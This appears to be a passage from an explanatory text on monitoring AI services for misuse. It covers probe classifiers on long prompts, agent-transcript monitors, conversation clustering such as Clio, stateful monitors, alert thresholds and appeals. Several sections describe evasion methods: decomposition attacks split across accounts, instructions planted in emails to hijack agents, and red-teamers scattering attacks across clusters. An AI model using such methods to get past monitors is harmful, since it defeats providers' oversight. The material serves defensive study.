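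Nearly all the roughly 3,200 training examples were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. To test long prompts, the team placed harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code. They did the same with harmless requests, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
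|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8% | 0% | 44% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard model | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

This is close to covariate shift. A request that counts as an attack in a short prompt also counts as one in a long prompt, but the training data had no long prompts. The shift was also harmful for the first two probes, whose recall fell from around 90 percent to 12 percent or less. An operator who watched only the number of flags might have missed the problem, because these probes hardly ever flagged harmless long prompts.

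The linear probe fails because it averages over the prompt's tokens. A 100-token harmful request is about one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens, and each gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The harmful tokens account for 99 percent of the total weight if the prompt has 900 ordinary tokens, but only 10 percent if it has 900,000.

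Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance.

The team's preferred probe takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd token, and using the highest means that a harmful passage still produces a high score however much code surrounds it. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, but training it took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

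They also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that performed about as well as the preferred one and also relied on the highest scores.

Kramár and colleagues' other response was a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts in between. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide.

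Other shifts remained a problem. The preferred probe missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several messages and 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, compared with 14 percent and 21 percent for Flash. An older kind of linear probe missed only 5 percent of the attacks that developed over several messages, but it flagged 75 percent of harmless conversations about security that had the same structure. Google has put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products, though the team says its methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

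It is unclear whether Anthropic's probe has the same weakness, because Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes and classifiers on recorded attacks. The Gemini probes failed on far longer conversations.

A change in format can also disable a monitor. Pramod and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's standard input format silently drops the results of an agent's tool calls, so they had to rewrite those results as user messages. In another case, a monitoring model used its whole output allowance on preliminary reasoning and produced no score. Each time this happened, the software recorded the lowest score, and the monitor did no better than chance. An operator could notice this failure without any labels, because the number of distinct scores had fallen from 303 to 10.

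A provider should therefore treat a new input format as the hospital would treat a new site. Before allowing longer prompts, file uploads or new tools, it can insert known attacks into the new format and measure recall again. It should also insert harmless requests to measure the false-positive rate.

### Judging what an agent does

Agents make screening harder because the text a monitor reads may come from users, websites, emails and other programs. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts to compare monitors on two threats. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, someone else plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it.

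They tested 17 configurations, of which 14 were ordinary language models with monitoring instructions and three were guard models. Each monitor gave suspicion scores as the conversation progressed. The main overall measure was the AUC (the AUROC used earlier), which here measures how well a monitor's peak score for each transcript separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

The benchmark also records when a monitor raises its first flag. The harm window runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful, E, to the action that carries out the harmful goal, X. If the first flag comes at message t, the monitor gets credit only when

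E ≤ t ≤ X

In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, a user leads an agent through a scheme to steal passwords. The window for flagging the conversation runs from message 25, when the agent sets out to send the deceptive emails, to message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would have no evidence behind it, and one at message 71 would come too late to prevent the theft.

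The table gives results for four monitors that all used the model Gemma 4 26B. Recall and the share of first flags inside the window are for an operator who accepts false positives on at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
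| Content of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations that another call to the model selected | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged content was nearly useless against injection because every injection transcript contains the planted instruction. The harmless ones differ only in that the agent ignores it. The dashes mean that no threshold kept false positives within 10 percent, and the lowest false positive rate this monitor could reach was 63 percent. When the researchers asked the monitor to judge the agent's latest action instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. This change improved injection detection on all nine models they tested both ways, though a model with two billion parameters reached only 0.81.

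Monitors had high AUCs on decomposition attacks but timed their flags poorly. The AUC depends on a transcript's highest score, wherever that score occurs, so a monitor that gives a high score at the first mention of employee emails can do as well as one that does so only when the agent starts to deceive someone. Most of the badly timed flags were early. At its best setting for timing, the content monitor first flagged 57 percent of harmful transcripts before the agent had done anything harmful. Many of the 21 early flags that the researchers examined fell on preparatory steps.

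The timing scores probably make the monitors look worse than they are. The content monitor also reads user messages, so it often flagged a harmful request one message before the agent acted on it. After the researchers allowed for this, it performed about as well as the monitor that judged actions. An early flag on a harmful conversation still prevents the harm if the provider blocks the agent at once, but it is less useful to a human reviewer, who would see a conversation where nothing bad had happened yet. The scores are also too high in one respect, because the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data. For decomposition attacks, setting the thresholds on separate harmless data lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

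The transcripts are artificial. Gemma 4 wrote all the agent's new messages and simulated the results of its tools, although the harmful tasks came from earlier benchmarks. Language models also marked where harm began in the decomposition attacks. Two different models labelled 40 of these transcripts and chose the same message in 67.5 percent of them. No attacker tried to evade the monitors in the main tests, so recall would probably be lower against an attacker who did.

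The researchers also made copies of harmful decomposition transcripts in which the agent refuses just before its first harmful action. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies on most models. If the monitor is meant to stop the agent, these flags are false alarms, because the agent had already stopped. But the user did ask for the harmful steps, and a provider investigating the account would want to know that.

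## Finding misuse spread over many conversations or accounts

Some misuse isn't visible in any single conversation. In a decomposition attack, someone may send each piece of the task in a new conversation, perhaps from a new account. In other cases, each request may be allowed, and only the scale or coordination breaks the rules, as when hundreds of automated accounts write spam. Even an accurate detector may miss both kinds of misuse if it judges each conversation separately.

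Grouping conversations helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose a monitor gives a mildly suspicious score to 10 percent of harmless conversations and to 30 percent of the pieces of a split-up attack. One such score is little evidence of an attack. But if 100 conversations belong together and 30 of them are mildly suspicious, the chance of getting at least that many from independent harmless conversations is about one in 40 million. Harmless conversations aren't always independent, though. A hundred students on the same computer security course might also produce 30 such scores, because they all ask about the same exercises. An investigator therefore needs to know which conversations belong together and why.

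### Signals that link conversations

| Signal | What an investigator might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | Many accounts ask for the same thing in different words | A homework deadline |
| Shared prompt structure | Requests from different accounts follow one template | A popular app, or a prompt copied from a website |
| Timing | Accounts start, stop or change tasks together | Office hours |
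| Payment data | Several accounts use the same card | A family or a small company |
| Network data | Several accounts use the same internet address | A university |

Anthropic used several of these signals in the distillation cases described earlier. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

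Linked accounts don't always have a common purpose. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A provider that had linked all those accounts would still have to examine the requests to identify the distillation.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having staff read them all. It takes a sample of conversations and processes them in five steps:

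1. Summarise. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Embed. Another model turns each summary into an embedding.
3. Cluster. An algorithm called k-means groups summaries with similar embeddings.
4. Label. A larger language model reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
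5. Arrange in a hierarchy. A language model helps sort the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with about ten headings and work down to a thousand or more clusters.

K-means looks for k centres that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖eᵢ − c₍ᵢ₎‖²

where eᵢ is the embedding of summary i and c₍ᵢ₎ is the centre nearest to it. The algorithm assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats.

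Embedding summaries instead of full conversations places conversations with the same aim close together, even if the users write very differently. What counts as similar depends on the question used in the first step. Asking about the user's task groups conversations by task, while asking about prompting style could group accounts that use the same template.

The team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, of which $45 went on the first step. They tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94 percent in the right broad category. On a similar set about harmful topics, the figure was 84 percent. Human reviewers judged 96 percent of 200 summaries of real conversations accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summaries left out some requests but tended to keep the more harmful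 ones.

### What Clio found

One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure. In a third case, traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Some of these campaigns varied their text enough to avoid a search for matching strings, but their summaries still landed in the same cluster.

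Anthropic also used Clio to look for harms that nobody had predicted. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. In the months before that year's US elections, they had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then clustered them. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy forbids.

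These cases are good evidence that clustering can find abuse that single-conversation detectors miss. The recall of clustering is unknown because nobody knows how many campaigns it missed. Tamkin and colleagues also don't say how many accounts Anthropic removed. Authorised staff review suspicious clusters and may read flagged conversations, and Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically because of a cluster.

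### Checking the existing classifiers

Clio can also show where a provider's other detectors make mistakes. The team had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71.

The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and 60 percent in a cluster of requests for an extremely sexual and violent novel.

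The 31 percent isn't the classifiers' recall, because some conversations in the cluster may have broken no rule. The ratings can also be wrong. On 200 conversations, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.84, which is high, but the raters and the classifiers might still miss some of the same things. A correlation between cluster averages can also be high despite individual errors, because a classifier could flag the right number of conversations in every cluster but the wrong ones.

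Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In their cost estimate, the average cluster has 100 conversations. If one of them was a request for help with a bomb, the cluster's label would probably describe the other 99. Single-conversation detectors suit such cases better, so a provider needs both kinds of tool.

### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and begun to let outsiders design studies with it. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations but received only cluster descriptions and counts. If a study finds clusters that suggest misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its own enforcement team.

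Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the labels used in the pilot can overstate harm. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a problem even when there was none. The labelling instructions add to this by slightly favouring clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic withheld one question's results from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading clusters. It advises researchers to allow "nothing notable" as an answer, or to cluster only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

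Testing the questions beforehand didn't always reveal such problems. The outside teams tried theirs on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. But WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Distribution shift can therefore affect auditing tools as well as classifiers.

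Employers that use Claude can now request reports that sort a sample of a team's conversations by type of work, according to Qazinform's *Using Claude at work?* The reports are for tracking costs and adoption, and Anthropic says they aren't meant for judging individual staff, but a list of tasks could also reveal out-of-scope use. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* reports that the reporting tool hides names by default. A company can let some managers reveal them, and the tool logs each time they do. Sessions about health, politics, trade unions or harassment complaints count only towards overall statistics.

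### Privacy

Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, so any system that reads millions of conversations is a privacy risk. Clio has four layers of protection when used for research. The summaries leave out private details, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the labelling model has instructions to omit private information, and a final model removes any cluster description that still contains some. Anthropic tells users that these research runs give its employees no access to raw conversations.

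Unlike other runs, those for safety purposes skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Without that link, Anthropic couldn't tell which accounts to act against. But users' privacy depends on who has access and what Anthropic lets them do with it. Anthropic limits access to a small number of staff and excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

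In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested the research protections directly. They built their own copy of Clio and gave it artificial medical conversations mixed with real conversations from WildChat. Their simulated attacker adds conversations to the data, then reads the published cluster descriptions to try to learn a particular person's illness. Knowing only the person's age, sex and one symptom, they succeeded in up to 65 percent of cases, and when they gave an answer, it was almost never wrong. The model meant to catch private information missed serious leaks. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the system analysed 100,000 at a time.

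Anthropic accepts that such an attack is possible but considers it far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes a study's sampling period only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to add conversations or which questions the study would ask. The added conversations would also have to be picked by random sampling and get past human review. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users in the pilot's data and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially.

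Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that distillers already send Claude millions of conversations. They also object that the audit didn't consider this kind of attacker. This criticism is fair because the Imperial team worked only from the finished clusters and couldn't add conversations. But the experiment made things easier for the attacker, because the victim's conversation was always in the data. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker can get more of their own conversations into the sample by adding more, but the victim's conversation still has only a 0.1 percent chance of being included.

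A stronger protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. A system M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set E of possible outputs,

P(M(x) in E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) in E) + δ

Here ε is a privacy setting, not the tolerance or the share of misuse it stood for earlier, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. When ε is 1, the probability of any output with a conversation included is at most about 2.7 times the probability without it, plus δ.

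*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system adds random noise when finding cluster centres, counting conversations and picking the most common keywords in each cluster. A language model then writes each cluster's description from the keywords alone, so it has no private text to reveal. The descriptions are less detailed as a result.

In Urania, a record is one conversation, so the guarantee weakens for people who have many. For a user with 20 conversations, the factor of 2.7 could grow to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is practically no protection. A provider could fix this by limiting how many conversations each user contributes. Differential privacy suits published reports, where a campaign of thousands of conversations would probably still be visible. A provider can't use it for the results it shows enforcement staff, because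 they need to identify accounts.

### A monitor that remembers

Clio analyses conversations after they happen, which may be too late. In a 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor that does this while requests are still arriving. It handles each request in four steps:

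1. Score. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Embed. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, e.
3. Assign. The system compares e with the centre c of each existing cluster and picks the one with the highest similarity, e · c. If even that similarity is too low, it starts a new cluster. Otherwise it adds the request to the cluster and updates the centre.
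4. Escalate. If the request's own score is high, or the cluster has gathered enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

The next related request goes to the language model once a cluster's k highest scores each exceed one threshold and their sum exceeds another. Suppose k is five, the first threshold is 0.3 and the second is 2. Five requests from five accounts score 0.35, 0.4, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. An ordinary monitor that refuses only requests above 0.8 would allow them all. But each score exceeds 0.3 and they add up to 2.1, so the language model checks the next related request. Opening a new account doesn't give the attacker a fresh start, because requests join clusters by content.

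The monitor stays fast because it compares each request only with cluster centres. With 100,000 earlier conversations in 1,000 clusters, it makes 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. About 99 percent of requests took little longer than with an ordinary monitor, because few requests reached the final step.

The team tested the monitor on attacks in which one AI model divided a hacking exercise among several agents, each in its own session. They mixed these sessions with harmless ones and compared the stateful monitor with an ordinary one that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused any part of it.

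| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Stateful monitor: recall | False positives | Ordinary monitor: recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, lenient setting | 85% | 4.3% | 85% | 9.0% |

The stateful monitor also stopped attacks sooner. At the lenient setting, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor that detected 68 percent of attacks.

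Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. This is probably because harmless requests crowd out the attack's. Suppose the language model receives the ten most suspicious entries in a cluster, and eight pieces of an attack score about 0.5. If 1 percent of harmless requests score higher, 100 harmless requests in the cluster add one entry above the attack's, but 2,000 add 20 and push the attack off the list. The recall gap in the table is 6 to 12 points with the smaller background and 11 with the larger one, but these figures don't isolate the effect because the false-positive rates differ.

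There were 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, a ratio of 100 to 1, and 1.47 percent of the harmless ones, about 400, were refused. Even if every harmful conversation was refused too, about three in five of the refused conversations were harmless. A real provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, which would make this share larger. The 1.47 percent rate is about 30 times the 0.05 percent of live traffic that Anthropic's latest single-conversation classifiers would have refused, although those look for a different kind of misuse.

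The traffic was also simulated, and results on real traffic could easily be worse. The harmless sessions came from public collections of coding and web-browsing tasks, which probably include less legitimate security work that looks like an attack than a real service would see. The attacks came from a separate source, so differences between the embeddings may partly reflect where the sessions came from.

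Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that an attack could be scattered over neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, so the final version consults several related clusters. Old, ambiguous requests also stayed in memory and caused false alarms. To the team's surprise, the monitor was good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak try many variants, often from several accounts. A determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) similarly found that attackers could often get past an earlier stateful monitor by splitting up their tasks.

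### When ordinary users act together

The students on the security course are an example of a general problem. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied how well a provider can find accounts that are working together to distill its model from their requests alone, without payment or network data. A group of these accounts stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week.

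In the worst case, a real group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

recall ≤ α / π

Suppose a company tests the model from several accounts in one week out of five, and its requests look just like a distiller's. A provider that allows false alarms in 1 percent of weeks can then detect at most 5 percent of distillation campaigns that look like this. As with the conversations that Xiaomi replayed, the provider has to rely on information about the accounts, such as a contract with the company.

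Khilar tested several detectors on WildChat, treating each internet address as an account and adding 50 accounts that sent prompts from public training datasets. On 17 weeks of held-out data, the detectors caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. But the 50 accounts made up at least 14 percent of the accounts monitored. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, no detector caught most campaigns while keeping false alarms low, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05 percent.

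In earlier weeks of the data, one detector raised an alarm about 80 percent of the time when groups of 3 or 10 accounts ran a standard mathematics test, as often as it did for real distillation. When it detected a campaign, nearly all the accounts it flagged had taken part, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of those involved.

The results were much better when the provider already knew some of the guilty accounts. Starting from 30 percent of them, the method found 96 to 100 percent of the whole group, although Khilar assumed that the provider knew the group's size and set the thresholds using the test data. A provider could use payment or network records to identify the first few accounts, then compare requests to find others that had hidden those links.

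## Setting alert thresholds and acting on alerts

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so it flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 0.9 percent. If the provider banned the user behind every flagged conversation, it would ban about 111 innocent users for each guilty one.

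At the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000, for half the flags to be correct. Confirming such a low rate takes a large test set. If a monitor flags none of 300 harmless test conversations, its measured precision is 100 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its false-positive rate still reaches 1.3 percent. The provider would need about 38,000 harmless conversations with no flags to lower that limit to 0.01 percent. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, accounts for this uncertainty by calculating precision from the lower limit on recall and the upper limit on the false-positive rate. It assumes that 1 to 10 percent of texts are harmful, at least 100 times the share in this example.

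A provider can also raise precision by checking fewer conversations. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks may make up a larger share of cases. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations ask an agent to probe a computer network, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If the same monitor checked only these, it would flag 72 harmful and 199 harmless conversations, a precision of 27 percent. But the other 20 harmful conversations would go unchecked, and the false-positive rate would probably exceed 1 percent because honest network probing looks so much like an attack.

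### Why two stages err together

The provider could instead send every flagged conversation to a second monitor. If this monitor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it flags 81 of the 90 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, which raises precision to 45 percent.

Real monitors tend to stumble over the same conversations. A lecture on how malware spreads contains suspicious words, describes a crime and asks for technical detail, so it may alarm both a small classifier and a large language model. The correlation φ measures this overlap. It is 0 when two monitors' errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. If each monitor flags a share f of harmless conversations, then

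P(both flag) = f² + φ f(1 − f)

The same formula works for harmful conversations, with recall in place of f.

| φ | Harmful, flagged by both | Harmless, flagged by both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 81 | 595 | 12% |
| 0.30 | 84 | 3,070 | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 88 | 7,524 | 1.2% |

Even a slight correlation removes most of the benefit. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an experiment on seven jailbreak defences in which the correlation (φ) was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 measurable pairs. These figures are for missed attacks, and correlations between false alarms may differ. Nearly all the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the defences failed together mainly because some attacks were hard for all of them to stop.

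Language models also share mistakes on ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models improved, and question difficulty explained little of the trend in its data. A provider that replaces its second monitor with a better model may therefore gain less than the new model's accuracy suggests.

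When either monitor can block a conversation alone, correlated errors instead increase the share of harmful conversations that both miss. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of harmful conversations would together miss 1 percent if their errors were independent, but 3.7 percent if their errors had a correlation (φ) of 0.30. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a design for layered safeguards, proves that without independence the only guarantee is that the layers together miss no more than the best layer misses alone.

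The provider can measure the second monitor's false-positive rate on conversations the first has already flagged, rather than guessing φ. In the third row of the table, that rate is 31 percent instead of 1 percent. Giving the second monitor different information, such as the account's history, helps because another reading of the same text is likely to repeat the first monitor's mistake.

### Choosing the threshold

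Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and recall together. Suppose the provider measures its monitor at three settings:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 |
| High | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 |

If its staff can review 1,070 conversations a day, they have just enough time to read everything flagged at the medium threshold, including 70 harmful conversations. At the low threshold, they could read only about a tenth of the flagged conversations, and if they picked them at random, they would find nine or ten harmful ones. If they started with the highest scores, they would read the same conversations as at the medium threshold and still find the 70. The order of the queue therefore matters at least as much as the threshold. The order should also account for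 severity, so that reviewers see a possible bomb plot before spam.

Where a flag leads straight to a block, the provider has to weigh the costs of mistakes. If a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds

1 / (1 + r)

With the three settings above, the high threshold has the lowest total loss if r is below 30, the medium one if r is between 30 and 450, and the low one if r is above 450. Spam may belong in the lowest range, and help with a biological weapon surely belongs in the highest. Nobody can measure r precisely, but a provider that writes down its estimate can at least check whether its thresholds match it.

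Anthropic chose a very low threshold for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because a miss could be catastrophic. A year earlier, Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* had described the company's policy of targeting only the most pernicious misuse. To make false alarms less disruptive, Anthropic sent blocked questions to a weaker model, so users still got an answer. In August it rewrote the policy behind the classifier, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85 percent fewer biology blocks in its tests. It gave no figure for recall, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier also let more harmful requests through.

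### Blocking now or reviewing later

A block during a conversation can prevent harm, but the monitor has to trigger it within moments, and a mistaken block interrupts someone's work. A reviewer can take time to read the rest of the conversation and the account's history. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of staff time and reduces the user's privacy, but if the alarm is correct, the review may come too late to prevent the harm.

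The provider can combine blocking with review. With the settings above, it could block conversations at the high threshold, which would stop 40 harmful conversations and interrupt 100 harmless ones. It could send everything between the medium and high thresholds to reviewers, who would get 30 harmful conversations and 900 harmless ones. The provider should block at a much lower score when a single answer could cause irreversible harm. Coordinated spam is better suited to later review, because one message does little damage and the evidence is in the pattern across messages.

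Attackers can also use visible blocks to work out where the threshold is. Anthropic at first didn't tell users that it was limiting Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models. The company explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and have very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026, *11th June 2026*). After researchers complained, Anthropic made the limits visible. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong tradeoff, and that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hidden limits also make mistakes harder to find, because users who don't know about a limit can't report that it affected them by mistake.

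### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can respond to flagged activity in many ways besides blocking or ignoring it. The more a response would hurt an innocent user, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

| Response | Evidence it should require | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A mildly suspicious score | Some loss of privacy |
| Warn | One clear violation or several weaker signs | Annoyance, or fear of asking legitimate questions |
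| Refuse, or switch to a weaker model | A score above the blocking threshold | An unfinished task |
| Limit access | Repeated flags, compared with similar accounts | Hours or days of disrupted work |
| Suspend | A serious pattern, or signs that someone has stolen the account | Temporary loss of access |
| Ban | A reviewer's judgment in context, or a match with known illegal material | Lasting loss of access |
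| Notify authorities | A serious danger that trained staff find credible | A police investigation |

Published policies broadly follow such a scale. OpenAI typically warns users or blocks a response, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists severity, past violations and legal requirements among the factors the company considers. For its most capable cyber models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on access while the company reviews suspicious activity.

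Repeated flags are strong evidence only if the monitor's errors are independent. In the opening example, a single flag means a 0.9 percent chance that a conversation is harmful. If a user's conversations were either all harmful or all harmless, and the errors were independent, two flags would raise the chance to 45 percent and three to 99 percent. But someone who analyses malware for a living may trigger the same false alarm every day. The number of false alarms also grows with usage. Anthropic warns business customers based on thresholds for violations across their whole account. A customer with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would collect 1,000 flags a day at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so a fair threshold has to depend on the rate of flags as well as their number.

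The account's owner may also be innocent even when the misuse is real. In September 2026, Anthropic described criminals who stole a company's key for AI models and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The provider should disable a stolen key immediately and contact the owner, but not permanently ban them, because they are a victim too.

Providers don't need repeated evidence when an image is already known to be illegal. They compare a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image with databases of known child abuse material. A match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts the two separately.

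### Human review and appeals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers then read it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon and a date. This flexibility probably catches some threats that a checklist would miss, but it makes decisions harder to predict or audit.

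When a government asks for data, OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

Banned users of Claude can appeal through a form, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review. OpenAI accepts appeals by email, but says only that it "may" give users details and reasons for a decision. For people covered by Britain's Online Safety Act, OpenAI aims to complete reviews within ten business days, which is a long wait for someone whose job depends on the service. For an appeal to be useful, the user needs to know the specific reason for the decision, and ideally the reviewer should be someone who did not make it.

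Human review also depends on stored conversations. Anthropic's programme giving security professionals wider access requires human review of flags by default. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support such review, so only customers with a special exemption from data retention can use the programme there.

### Overloaded reviewers

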